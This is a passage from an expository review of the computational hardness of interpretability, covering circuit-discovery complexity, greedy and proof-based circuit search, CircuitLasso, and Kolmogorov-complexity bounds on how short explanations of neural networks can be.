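4. If the output is the same as the full network's, move the "works" mark to that point. Otherwise move the "fails" mark there.
5. Repeat until the marks are one neuron apart. Return the circuit at the "works" mark, with the neuron between the marks as the breaking point.

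The algorithm always succeeds if the empty network fails, because some deletion must turn a working circuit into a failing one. Each run halves the distance between the marks, so 300 neurons take at most 9 runs.

The result depends heavily on the order of deletion. Suppose the investigator deletes the neurons of the clique network in the order a, b, c, d, e, then the lines, then the input and output. After a is deleted, the lines bc, cd and de are still active and the output is still 1. After b is deleted too, only two lines are active and the output is 0. The algorithm returns a circuit of 11 neurons with b as its breaking point, including the neurons for ab and ac, which do nothing without a. If the order starts with d, e, cd and de, the algorithm returns the minimum circuit of 8 neurons. The difficulty of the original problem therefore reappears in choosing a good order. In practice, one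 can use the weights or gradients (measures of how strongly each neuron affects the output) to guess which neurons to delete first.

A similar algorithm finds quasi-minimal patched circuits. Some questions about redundancy are also manageable. For example, one can check whether a network's output on a given input stays the same no matter which neurons in a group of 20 are deleted by testing all 1,048,576 subsets of the group, however large the rest of the network is.

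### Why ACDC finds quasi-minimal circuits

ACDC, an automated circuit discovery method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tries removing each component of a network in turn and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard. They argue that it gives interesting results in some cases because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. For instance, if the method has to keep the last component it tries to remove, that component is a breaking point of the final circuit.

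The clique network shows how a greedy method of this kind can miss the minimum. If the method removes a first, it can then remove ab and ac, leaving 9 neurons: the input, the output, and those for b, c, d, e, bc, cd and de. None of these can be removed, so the circuit is minimal. But to reach the 8-neuron circuit, the method would have to restore a, and it never restores neurons.

In other networks, greedy deletion may not reach a minimal circuit. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to an output value and another subtracts 2. Deleting either one alone changes the output by 2, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. A method that tests one neuron at a time and tolerates an error of 1 therefore keeps both. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether some other efficient method always finds a minimal circuit, with no bound on the circuit's size.

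They use the same account to explain several complaints about automated circuit discovery. The circuits it finds often fail on inputs outside the test set, contain unnecessary parts, and vary in quality with the task and the method's settings.

### Finding an explanation and checking one

Checking a proposed circuit on a given input is quick, but showing that it is the smallest possible takes much more computation, because one has to rule out every smaller circuit. For sufficient circuits on a given input, deciding whether no smaller circuit exists is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of deciding whether one exists, which is NP-complete.

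Barceló and colleagues had already separated finding from checking for explanations in terms of input features. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values settle the output, whatever values the remaining features take. Their example is a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. They compared three types of model:

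| Model | Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Is this set of features a sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (no hidden layers) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A short explanation is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature contributes separately to a single sum. The algorithm ranks the features by how much they support the output and tests whether fixing the top k is enough to guarantee it. Suppose three features have weights 3, 2 and 1, the bias is −2.5 and all three features are 1. Fixing the first feature is enough. Even if the other two drop to 0, the sum is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the output stays 1.

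In a multi-layer perceptron, the features can interact in any way that a logical formula can express, so there may be no such ranking. Even checking an explanation is hard, because if it fixes 10 of 100 features, the other 90 can take 2⁹⁰ combinations of values, and any of them might change the output. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

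Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. They do not claim this is the right definition of interpretability, and the ranking depends on the question. Counting how many ways of filling in the missing features lead to a given output is easy for decision diagrams but #P-complete for perceptrons.

### When greedy deletion comes with a guarantee

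*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) works out when greedy deletion of input features succeeds. It relaxes the definition of a sufficient reason so that the output only has to stay the same with probability at least δ when the remaining features vary at random. A local explanation must meet this threshold for one input, while a global one must meet it on average over a distribution of inputs, such as a dataset.

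Their greedy algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the probability least. It stops when removing any remaining feature would take the probability below δ. The result is guaranteed to be minimal if removing a feature never raises the probability, a property called monotonicity.

Local explanations can lack this property. Suppose a model looks at the colours of two lamps, each equally likely to be red, green or blue, and outputs 1 if both are red or neither is. In the case to be explained, both are red. The probability that the output stays 1 depends on which lamps the explanation fixes:

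| Lamps fixed | Probability for this input | Average over all nine inputs |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| one | 1/3 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| none | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 41/81 ≈ 0.51 |

With δ = 0.5, greedy deletion stops immediately for this input, even though the empty explanation would pass, because removing either lamp alone lowers the probability to 1/3. The averages in the last column fall steadily, so the greedy algorithm does not get stuck on the global version. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global average is always monotone. Intuitively, knowing more features can mislead in a particular case but cannot make the output harder to predict on average.

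It follows that an efficient algorithm can find a minimal global explanation over a fixed dataset for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. For neural networks, the corresponding local problem is NP-hard. This is compatible with the result for circuits, where global questions are at least as hard as local ones, because the two papers define "global" differently. Adolfi and colleagues require agreement on every possible input, while this result requires only good average performance over the dataset, whose examples a computer can go through one by one.

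A minimal global explanation is still not necessarily the smallest, and a model can have exponentially many minimal ones. Bassan and colleagues use a second greedy algorithm, which adds features instead of removing them, to find one close to the smallest. They look for a set of features whose change tends to flip the output. If the features are independent, the set found is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. For sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how strongly the features interact. For local explanations, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor, even with a single example, unless P = NP.

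These theorems are about input features. Greedy deletion of neurons would have the same guarantee only if the measure of error were monotone, and the two neurons that cancel each other show that it may not be.

### Proving that a part is unnecessary

Showing that a model is needlessly complex means showing that part of it can be removed without any loss. The preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies this problem for the inputs of a fixed decision system. An input is removable if the remaining inputs always determine the system's original decision, including any ties between best actions.

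Two cases that differ only in one input but lead to different decisions are enough to show that the input is needed. Showing that it is not needed requires proving that no such pair exists. Simas proves that checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact logical circuit and every combination of input values can occur, even with only two possible actions. Barceló and colleagues show that multi-layer perceptrons can efficiently simulate any logical circuit, so the same difficulty arises for neural networks.

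When all combinations of inputs can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves the decisions. It consists of every input that can change the decision while the others stay the same. Deciding whether at most k inputs suffice is then also coNP-complete, because we can prove that the answer is no by listing k + 1 such inputs, each with a pair of cases that shows it is needed.

If some combinations of inputs cannot occur, there may be several sets of inputs to choose from. For example, if two sensors always agree, either one can be removed but not both. Simas proves that deciding whether some set of at most k inputs suffices is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because it requires choosing a set and checking it against every case that can occur.

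Simas illustrates how much the set of cases matters with a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. The tree receives each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 distinct test images, but 15 are needed to reproduce them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Some of the inputs that show the extra four blocks are needed do not look like plausible handwriting.

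Simas got this result by comparing pairs of the tree's leaves instead of testing billions of inputs. This was enough because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs with a single prediction. The tree has 121 leaves, so there are at most 7,260 pairs. A compact circuit may not have this kind of structure. In that case, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even estimate the smallest number of inputs to within a factor much smaller than the length of the circuit's description.

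## Do the hardness results apply to trained networks?

The theorems about circuits cover every network of a given type, including those the proofs construct to encode a clique problem. Training instead starts with random weights and adjusts them to fit examples of a useful task, so it produces a narrow and unusual sample of the possible networks. If an efficient method failed only on networks outside that sample, the theorems would still be true but would not matter in practice.

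Engineers can train networks in practice even though a version of the problem is provably hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem by Blum and Rivest about a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs 0 or 1. It is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify a given list of examples correctly. Engineers still train far larger networks every day, partly because they use more neurons than the task needs and accept weights that get some examples wrong.

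### Why satisfiability solvers are a hopeful but limited comparison

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet solvers handle real-world formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021). *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that the same kind of solver often struggles with much smaller formulas that encode mathematical puzzles. One such puzzle is to prove that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) notes that solvers also cannot solve most random formulas at sizes where industrial ones are easy.

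Solvers presumably exploit some structure in industrial formulas. One candidate is community structure, in which the variables form groups with many links within groups and few between them. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure, so this property alone cannot explain the solvers' success. After more than two decades of work, researchers still have no mathematical description of the formulas that are easy in practice. The solvers' success therefore shows that an NP-complete problem can be manageable for the instances people need to solve, but it doesn't let us predict whether circuit discovery is another such case.

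Adolfi and colleagues warn that people often underestimate the limits on heuristics, methods that usually work but come with no guarantee. They cite *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012), which collects theorems on how rarely such methods can fail. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers on more than polynomially many inputs of some lengths.

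This still allows an algorithm to be wrong on a tiny share of inputs. For example, we can take any NP-complete problem and require that a question of m bits be followed by m² + 2 ones. The new problem is still NP-complete, and a 100-bit question becomes a string of 10,102 bits. A program that answers "no" to every string of that length is useless, but it is wrong on at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2^10,102 strings, because all the others have the wrong form. Error counts over all possible inputs are therefore a poor guide to how an algorithm performs on the inputs people care about, whether these are formulas or trained networks.

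### Are trained networks easy cases?

Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may have internal structure, such as redundancy, that would let general heuristics find good circuits. They say the evidence so far is against this, since automated methods often find poor circuits. They also defend worst-case analysis, arguing that researchers know too little about interpretability problems to justify extra assumptions.

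*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a similar difficulty with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output. The circuits EAP-IG finds change markedly when the investigator paraphrases the prompts that define the behaviour.

These failures are weak evidence of search hardness because they can have causes unrelated to how long a search takes. A heuristic may return a poor circuit because no short, faithful circuit exists. It may return different circuits for paraphrased prompts because several circuits fit, or because the sample of prompts is small.

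Researchers have nonetheless found explanations for some trained networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work by Huang and colleagues on small transformers that had learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks. They rewrote the transformers as programs, then isolated short subprograms that were sufficient for the behaviour. Such results show that training sometimes produces networks that are feasible to search, but one would expect this of small models on well-defined tasks.

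Better evidence of helpful structure would be a measurable property that trained networks share and a proof that the search is fast for any network with that property. Without these, one could run an exact method on trained networks of increasing size and see whether its running time grows slowly.

Evidence that short circuits are hard to find in trained networks would have to come from ordinary trained networks that are known to have one, and a wide range of methods would have to fail on them or take steeply increasing time. If researchers don't know that a short circuit exists, they can't tell whether a method failed because the search was hard or because there was nothing to find. In benchmarks with built-in circuits, the circuit is known to exist, but the networks are not typical products of training.

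### Circuits that come with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits using a verifier, a program for proving that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a region. They join the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network, then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance in that region. A greedy algorithm goes through the components and deletes each one only if this proof succeeds without it.

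The method can provide three kinds of guarantee:

- Input robustness means that the circuit matches the network on every input close to the given ones.
- Patching robustness means that the circuit still matches on the given inputs when the components outside it take any values that nearby inputs could produce.
- Minimality comes in several strengths, from quasi-minimal to minimum.

Hadad and colleagues tested input robustness on four small image networks. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image, in the other three. Each circuit had to cover three images and their surroundings. For comparison, they also ran a sampling-based version of the algorithm that checked each deletion on the three images alone, then used the verifier to test the finished circuits on the surroundings.

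| Images | Components in network | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that pass | Average size, with proof | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

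The sampling method took less than a third of a second on average, so requiring proof made the search thousands of times slower. The pass rates leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases where the verifier ran out of time.

The proven circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, and on the digit network the two methods mostly agree. With the smallest surroundings tested, the proven circuit had on average 2.6 neurons that were missing from the sampled one, and the sampled one had on average 0.7 that were missing from the proven one. Sampling finds most of the necessary neurons but deletes a few that matter only for nearby inputs.

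These figures depend heavily on the specification. In the table, each pixel of a digit can change by up to 0.01. If that limit is raised to 0.05, no sampled circuit passes, and the proven circuits contain 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. If the circuit only has to preserve half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits pass, with about five neurons each.

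Hadad and colleagues also identify a condition under which greedy deletion avoids the problem of two neurons that cancel each other. Suppose a circuit must match the network on all nearby inputs, whatever values the neurons outside it could take on those inputs. Adding a neuron to the circuit can then only remove ways to break the match, so error is monotone and a single pass of deletions produces a minimal circuit. The proof assumes that neuron values from different inputs can be combined freely, which is a demanding condition because neurons that respond to the same image rarely vary independently.

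To estimate how close a circuit is to the smallest possible one, they look for small groups of neurons whose removal breaks the full network. Under the same condition, every working circuit must include at least one neuron from each group, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. Finding that set is the NP-complete hitting set problem, but a solver built on satisfiability techniques works well at this scale.

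They applied this to 50 digit images, using thousands of verifier queries per image. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit matched the lower bound, so no smaller circuit could have worked. This is direct evidence that an easy method can find the smallest possible circuit in a trained network, though only in a very small one.

Verification is NP-hard for networks of this kind. It took about 20 seconds per neuron on the digit network. At that rate, one pass over a million neurons would take about 230 days, even if each query became no harder as the network grew. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

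### CircuitLasso: speed without a guarantee

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the search with a statistical estimate. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs a model on a set of inputs and records the values of its components. It then predicts each component as a weighted sum of earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The connections with nonzero weights form the circuit. The method needs no interventions or gradients through the model.

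If the investigator records d neurons at each of L locations, the cost is proportional to

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√η).

Here L(L − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of locations, d² is the number of possible connections between two locations, and η is how far the fit may be from the best one. Doubling d only quadruples the amount of computation, whereas the computation needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially.

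Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP-IG on 17 transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark with known circuits. CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, and EAP-IG took 49.1. Their accuracy was similar: CircuitLasso got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, and EAP-IG got 2.98 wrong. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections. Its speed advantage shrinks as the number of locations grows, because the computation it needs rises with roughly the square of that number, while EAP-IG's depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the prompts.

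The largest model Yin and colleagues tested was Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion weights. Instead of raw neurons, they used the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The task was only to rank the features at a single layer by how well they predicted a person's profession. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, a method based on interventions. Yin and colleagues traced circuits through several layers only in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model.

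The speed is compatible with the hardness theorems because CircuitLasso is not guaranteed to find a smallest circuit, or even a sufficient one. In deletion tests on GPT-2 small, its circuits were about as faithful as SHIFT's, but some of their connections were spurious. One linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues suspect that this link appeared because the two kinds of word often occur together in the sentences. A regression on recorded values cannot distinguish such co-occurrence from one feature affecting the other.

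### Three ways round hardness and what they cost

An investigator can make the search easier by looking for a circuit that meets a weaker condition. For a network of 72 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes at most 7 tests, while a single greedy pass takes 72. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed takes at most 2,628 tests. In the experiments by Hadad and colleagues, the quasi-minimal search finished first but stopped at larger circuits than the greedy pass.

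Another option is to accept approximate or local answers. Sampling is fast, but four out of five sampled circuits for the digit network failed on inputs barely different from those tested. Satisfiability solvers can handle local questions about sufficient circuits, but each answer covers only the inputs specified in the question. At three images per circuit, explaining a network's behaviour on 60,000 images would take 20,000 circuits, and none would be guaranteed to hold for a new image. Adolfi and colleagues suggest tolerating small errors in the network's output instead of in the size of the circuit, but leave open how much easier this would make the search.

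Nobody has to search for the explanation if someone recorded it while making the network. Whoever flipped coins to generate the secret 128-bit seed could have written it down. Ordinary training leaves no such record, because nobody chooses the mechanism that the network learns. Designers therefore have to restrict the network in advance. Transformer Programs, described in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, constrain the model and its training so that the finished network can be converted into a discrete program. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents models designed so that a solver can check claims about their circuits, for example that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a stated domain. The project turned to this approach after attempts to discover checkable circuits failed.

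However, developers must commit to the restrictions before training, so this approach doesn't help with networks that already exist. The restrictions may also make the network worse at its task, as can happen with networks trained to have small circuits. If the record is a separate explanation that the network learns to output alongside its answers, someone still has to check that the explanation matches how the network actually produces those answers.

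## When is there no short explanation to find?

Even a perfect search finds nothing if every acceptable explanation is too long. There are three recent arguments that this is true of capable AI systems. All three use Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of length. They start from the observation that an explanation that reproduces a network's behaviour exactly is itself a program with that behaviour, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. It is harder to show that the shortest program is long, or that an explanation with some errors must be long too.

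### How length trades off against error

Rao pairs the smallest achievable error, ε_N(k), with a second function, κ_N(ε), which is the smallest number of bits at which some explanation of N has an error of at most ε. They are two readings of the same curve:

ε_N(k) ≤ ε exactly when k ≥ κ_N(ε).

Irreducible length is then the claim that k is below κ_N(ε).

The table of 1,048,576 coin flips gives an idea of what the curve looks like. A program can store some of the rows and output the more common value for all the others, which is right for at least half of them:

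| Rows stored | Largest share of all rows that can be wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 0 |
| 786,432 | 1/8 |
| 524,288 | 1/4 |
| none | 1/2 |

Each stored row costs one bit, plus a short program to use them. Cleverer programs could do better.

Rao also gives a limit in the other direction, a theorem that for almost every table of this kind, every program up to nearly the full length of the table gets at least a quarter of the rows wrong. That is too strong, because the program that stores 786,432 rows gets at most an eighth wrong. But the proof does work for programs up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, so almost no table of coin flips has a program under 189,000 bits that gets more than three quarters of the rows right. If the behaviour is random enough, then, there may be no short explanation even when many errors are allowed.

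### What the complexity gap theorem leaves open

Rao's complexity gap theorem covers all networks, random or not. For a network N, let K(N) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the function N computes, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Any explanation whose complexity is below K(N) by more than a small constant must differ from N on at least one input, because an explanation that matched N everywhere would give a program for the same function shorter than K(N).

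The theorem does not limit how rare the disagreement can be. Suppose a network reads 1,000 bits and outputs 1 only if they match a password chosen by coin flips. Any exact program has to contain the password, so it takes about 1,000 bits. "The output is always 0" takes only a few bits and is wrong on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. With a million-bit password, the gap in complexity would be a thousand times wider and the mistake even rarer.

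Rao's error bound does not reflect this because it measures the worst case. If a network outputs 0 or 1, a short explanation that gets a single input wrong already has the largest possible error. The worst case is the right standard when looking for a hidden trigger, because the one input that the explanation gets wrong is the one that matters, but it is a poor standard for learning what the network usually does.

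Rao also claims that an explanation with an average error of zero must be as long as K(N). This is true if every input has some chance of occurring, but not if the distribution D leaves some inputs out. For example, a function of 20 bits might output 0 whenever the first bit is 0 and follow a table of coin flips whenever it is 1. If D contains only inputs that start with 0, the explanation "always 0" has an average error of zero, but K(N) is about 524,288 bits because coin flips determine half of the function's 2^20 outputs.

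The proof's error is in how it handles the missing inputs. Rao replaces N's behaviour on them with something simple, then argues that one could rebuild N from the simplified version plus a list of corrections, using fewer than K(N) bits. In this example, the corrections are the 524,288 coin flips, so listing them takes as many bits as the replacement saved.

Trained networks have many inputs of this kind. Almost every possible combination of pixels looks like television static, and training on photographs does little to control how a network responds to static. Much of K(N) could therefore come from describing behaviour that nobody will see or want explained.

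### Does length grow exponentially with the number of inputs?

Rao argues that networks with many inputs are especially hard to explain. The argument is about functions that take d numbers between 0 and 1 and are L-Lipschitz, which means moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L · r.

One can approximate such a function by cutting the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one output value for each. To keep the error below ε, each side of the space has to be cut into about L√d / 2ε pieces, which makes

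(L√d / 2ε)ᵈ cubes.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the number of cubes grows as follows:

| Number of inputs d | Cubes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ |

This shows that a certain length is always enough, but not that any function needs that length. For example, a function that always outputs 0.5 is also L-Lipschitz, and it can be explained very briefly no matter how many inputs it has.

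Rao adds a lower bound on the error to show that the growth is unavoidable. But solving this bound for k gives a minimum of only about d · log₂(L/ε) bits, or 332 bits for 100 inputs, which grows linearly with the number of inputs. The bound also fails for the function that always outputs 0.5, because the proof assumes that a function varies as much as the Lipschitz condition allows.

A counting argument shows that some functions need exponentially long explanations. If we cut each side of the space into four, we get 4ᵈ cubes, and we can flip a coin for each cube to decide whether the function has a bump 0.125 high or a dent 0.125 deep there. The slopes stay within the limit L = 1. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and most need about 4ᵈ bits, which is 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ bits for 100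 inputs.

No real network is like this, because its weights already describe it completely. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has an exact program of about 16 billion bits. That is far too long to read, but it would be the same length whether the network had 10 inputs or 10,000.

Rao gives a lower estimate for data that occupy only a small part of the input space, such as 1,000-dimensional data that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. The exponent is then 10 instead of 1,000. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is still roughly 10²⁵ boxes, far more than the weights would take.

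### Are local explanations shorter?

A local explanation only has to match the network near one input, so it never needs to be longer than a global one with the same worst-case error. Rao claims that the local explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/ε, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood.

This is right for very small neighbourhoods. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1 within a distance of 0.1, so "the output is about 0.7" is accurate enough, and it is short because it explains hardly anything.

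For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into smaller balls and describes a program that finds the ball containing the input and returns that ball's value. The number of balls is about (Lr/ε)ᵈ. With 100 inputs, doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it from 1 to about 10³⁰. The program must either store a value for each ball or contain a rule that computes the values, and the logarithmic bound includes the length of neither. A short rule may exist for a particular network, but the Lipschitz condition does not guarantee one.

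### The regulatory impossibility theorem

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. In the proof, capable systems can be arbitrarily complex, so some will be too complex for a person to take in. Any short explanation of those systems must contain errors, which Rao claims become non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows.

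The last step does not follow, because the bound on the error does not depend on the size of the gap. The password network can be arbitrarily complex and still have a one-line explanation that is almost never wrong. The theorem holds if "negligible" means no mistake on any possible input. If it means a small average error, the theorem holds for some systems, such as tables of coin flips, and fails for others.

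Rao suggests that existing rules may already demand the impossible, citing Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But a rule can be impossible in this sense only if it sets both a maximum length and a maximum error, and words like "enough" set neither. Rao's more useful proposal is that regulators state the kind of explanation they accept, its maximum length and the error they tolerate, and that they tolerate less error where the risks are higher. That would supply most of a specification, but whether a given system can meet it would still depend on κ_N(ε), which nobody knows how to calculate in general.

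### An inequality for systems that answer at random

Language models usually choose among several possible answers at random, so explaining one exactly means giving the probability of every answer. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a bound for such systems. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

- S be the model's surprise at the answer, −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives it
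- B be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x
- C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

Then

S + B + 2 log₂(B + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. "Completely faithful" means that a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the probability of every possible answer to x from the explanation, to any number of decimal places. The same inequality holds on average over all the prompts and correct answers in the environment where the model works.

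A good model assigns low surprise to correct answers, so if those answers are complex, B has to be large. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma because four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the model is good, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints the answer:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probabilities of the possible answers to x.
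2. Place the answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, and give each a segment as long as its probability.
3. Identify the correct answer by a binary fraction that lies inside its segment. Likely answers have long segments, so they need few digits. An answer with probability 1/8 needs at most 7 bits, 3 for the surprise and up to 4 extra.
4. Join a fixed decoding program, the explanation and the binary fraction into one program. It prints y, so it cannot be shorter than C(y|x).

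The logarithm in the inequality pays for marking where the explanation ends and the fraction begins.

Suzuki and Wang use the complexity of individual answers because, as they prove, the rule behind an environment can be arbitrarily complex even when a model with a short explanation predicts almost as well as possible. The same reason applies to the complexity gap theorem. To construct such a rule, they start with a simple one and slightly change the probabilities of two outcomes, at least one of which takes a very long program to write down. As with the password network, an exact description has to include the complicated detail, but ignoring it barely worsens the predictions.

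### What the inequality implies for a 300-word answer

English words average about 4.6 letters, so a 300-word answer has roughly 1,680 characters, including spaces, or 11,760 bits at 7 bits per character. The shortest program that prints the answer cannot be much longer than this, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. The bound therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer.

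The table leaves out the constant c and assumes that the explanation also uses 7 bits per character. The second and third rows use Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character.

| Answer | C(y\|x) | Surprise | Shortest explanation the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| random characters that the model predicts with certainty | 11,760 bits | 0 | about 300 words |
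| ordinary text that the model predicts with certainty | 1,680 bits | 0 | about 42 words |
| ordinary text that the model partly predicts | 1,680 bits | 1,000 bits | about 17 words |

People read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to the figures that Suzuki and Wang cite, so even the explanation in the first row would take less than a minute and a half. The bound does not exclude an explanation that a person could read. (It also does not show that one exists.)

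The constant weakens the bound further because it is negative and, in the proof, includes three times the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of only 4,000 bits (500 bytes) would contribute −12,000 bits, which cancels even the complexity of the random characters. A tighter proof might count the interpreter only once, but an interpreter for explanations in English would be much longer than 500 bytes.

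The bound can require longer explanations for larger outputs. An uncompressed image of a million pixels takes 24 million bits, so the bound could in principle require an explanation of about 610,000 words. That would happen only if the image had almost no regularity and the model still assigned a high probability to exactly that image. Image generators normally spread their probability over a huge number of possible pictures, so the surprise term for any one of them is large and accounts for much of the picture's complexity in the inequality.

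### Systems that store many facts

The inequality is more informative for global explanations. Suppose a model has memorised a directory of a million names, each with a random seven-digit telephone number. We can treat the list of names as a single prompt and the list of numbers as a single answer. The answer's surprise under the model is close to zero, but the answer contains about 23 million bits of information. A completely faithful global explanation must therefore be about that long, or roughly 590,000 words.

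A completely faithful explanation has to be long here, as it does for any system that has learned many unrelated facts. An investigator might still be satisfied with "the model looks up the name in a stored directory" and leave the directory to a computer. That explanation describes the mechanism but does not determine the numbers, so it is not completely faithful in the sense of the theorem.

The bound also becomes stronger if the explanation has to cover what happens inside the model. Suzuki and Wang point out that the same theorem applies when the internal values are added to the answer. A network with 32 layers, each with 4,096 values stored at 16 bits, produces about 2 million bits for every word or part of a word it processes. Much of this may be compressible, but an explanation that had to give every value exactly could be far too long to read.

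Suzuki and Wang conclude that policymakers should assume AI explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This is reasonable for systems that store millions of facts. Their broader claim, that the environments of large models are complex enough for the quadrilemma to apply, is a hypothesis. They support it by noting that programs generated text poorly before large language models existed, and they accept that nobody can calculate how complex these environments are.

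Exact descriptions of neural networks are far from readable. By one estimate, someone who read day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits. At that rate, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take 14 years to read.

### Counting everything an explanation needs

A short explanation often depends on other things that nobody counts as part of its length. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, an ICML 2026 paper, considers explanations that have to stand alone, meaning that they must take inputs, produce outputs, and be checkable by someone who does not have the original model.

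The behaviour to be explained is a finite list of inputs and outputs. The paper proves that anyone with an exact explanation of this behaviour can turn it into a program that reproduces the list. Apart from constant overheads, the complete explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program.

The complete explanation includes several parts that are easy to leave out:

- decoders, and adapters that convert inputs and outputs into the right form
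- selectors, which determine which local explanation applies to an input
- corrections for the cases where the explanation is wrong
- a certificate that lets someone check the result.

Listing the exceptions to a short rule can take a lot of space. Suppose a one-line rule matches 99 per cent of a table with 1,048,576 rows. Listing each of the 10,486 exceptions by its 20-bit row number takes about 210,000 bits, and the best general-purpose code takes about 85,000. The rule is still useful as an approximation, but an exact explanation has to include the exceptions. If they follow a simple pattern, such as every hundredth row, describing them takes only a few bits.

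Local explanations raise the same issue because they need a selector, a rule for choosing which explanation to use. For someone with thousands of local circuits and a new image, the rule for choosing a circuit may be as complicated as the network. The paper finds that local and approximate explanations shorten the total only if the selector, the set of disagreements or the adapter is simple. Its experiments on a variety of models found large gaps between the apparent and full size of explanations.

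This is a good reason to report the full size, but it is not evidence that the full size must be large, because the shortest program with the same behaviour might be short. Rao's gap theorem has the same limitation.

### The training recipe as an explanation

Kolmogorov complexity has a more basic problem as a measure of explanation. If a training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, training data and random seed together determine the network's weights. A program that repeats the training and then runs the resulting network on an input therefore reproduces the network's behaviour without error. By Rao's definition, this program is a perfect explanation, and it can be much shorter than the weights.

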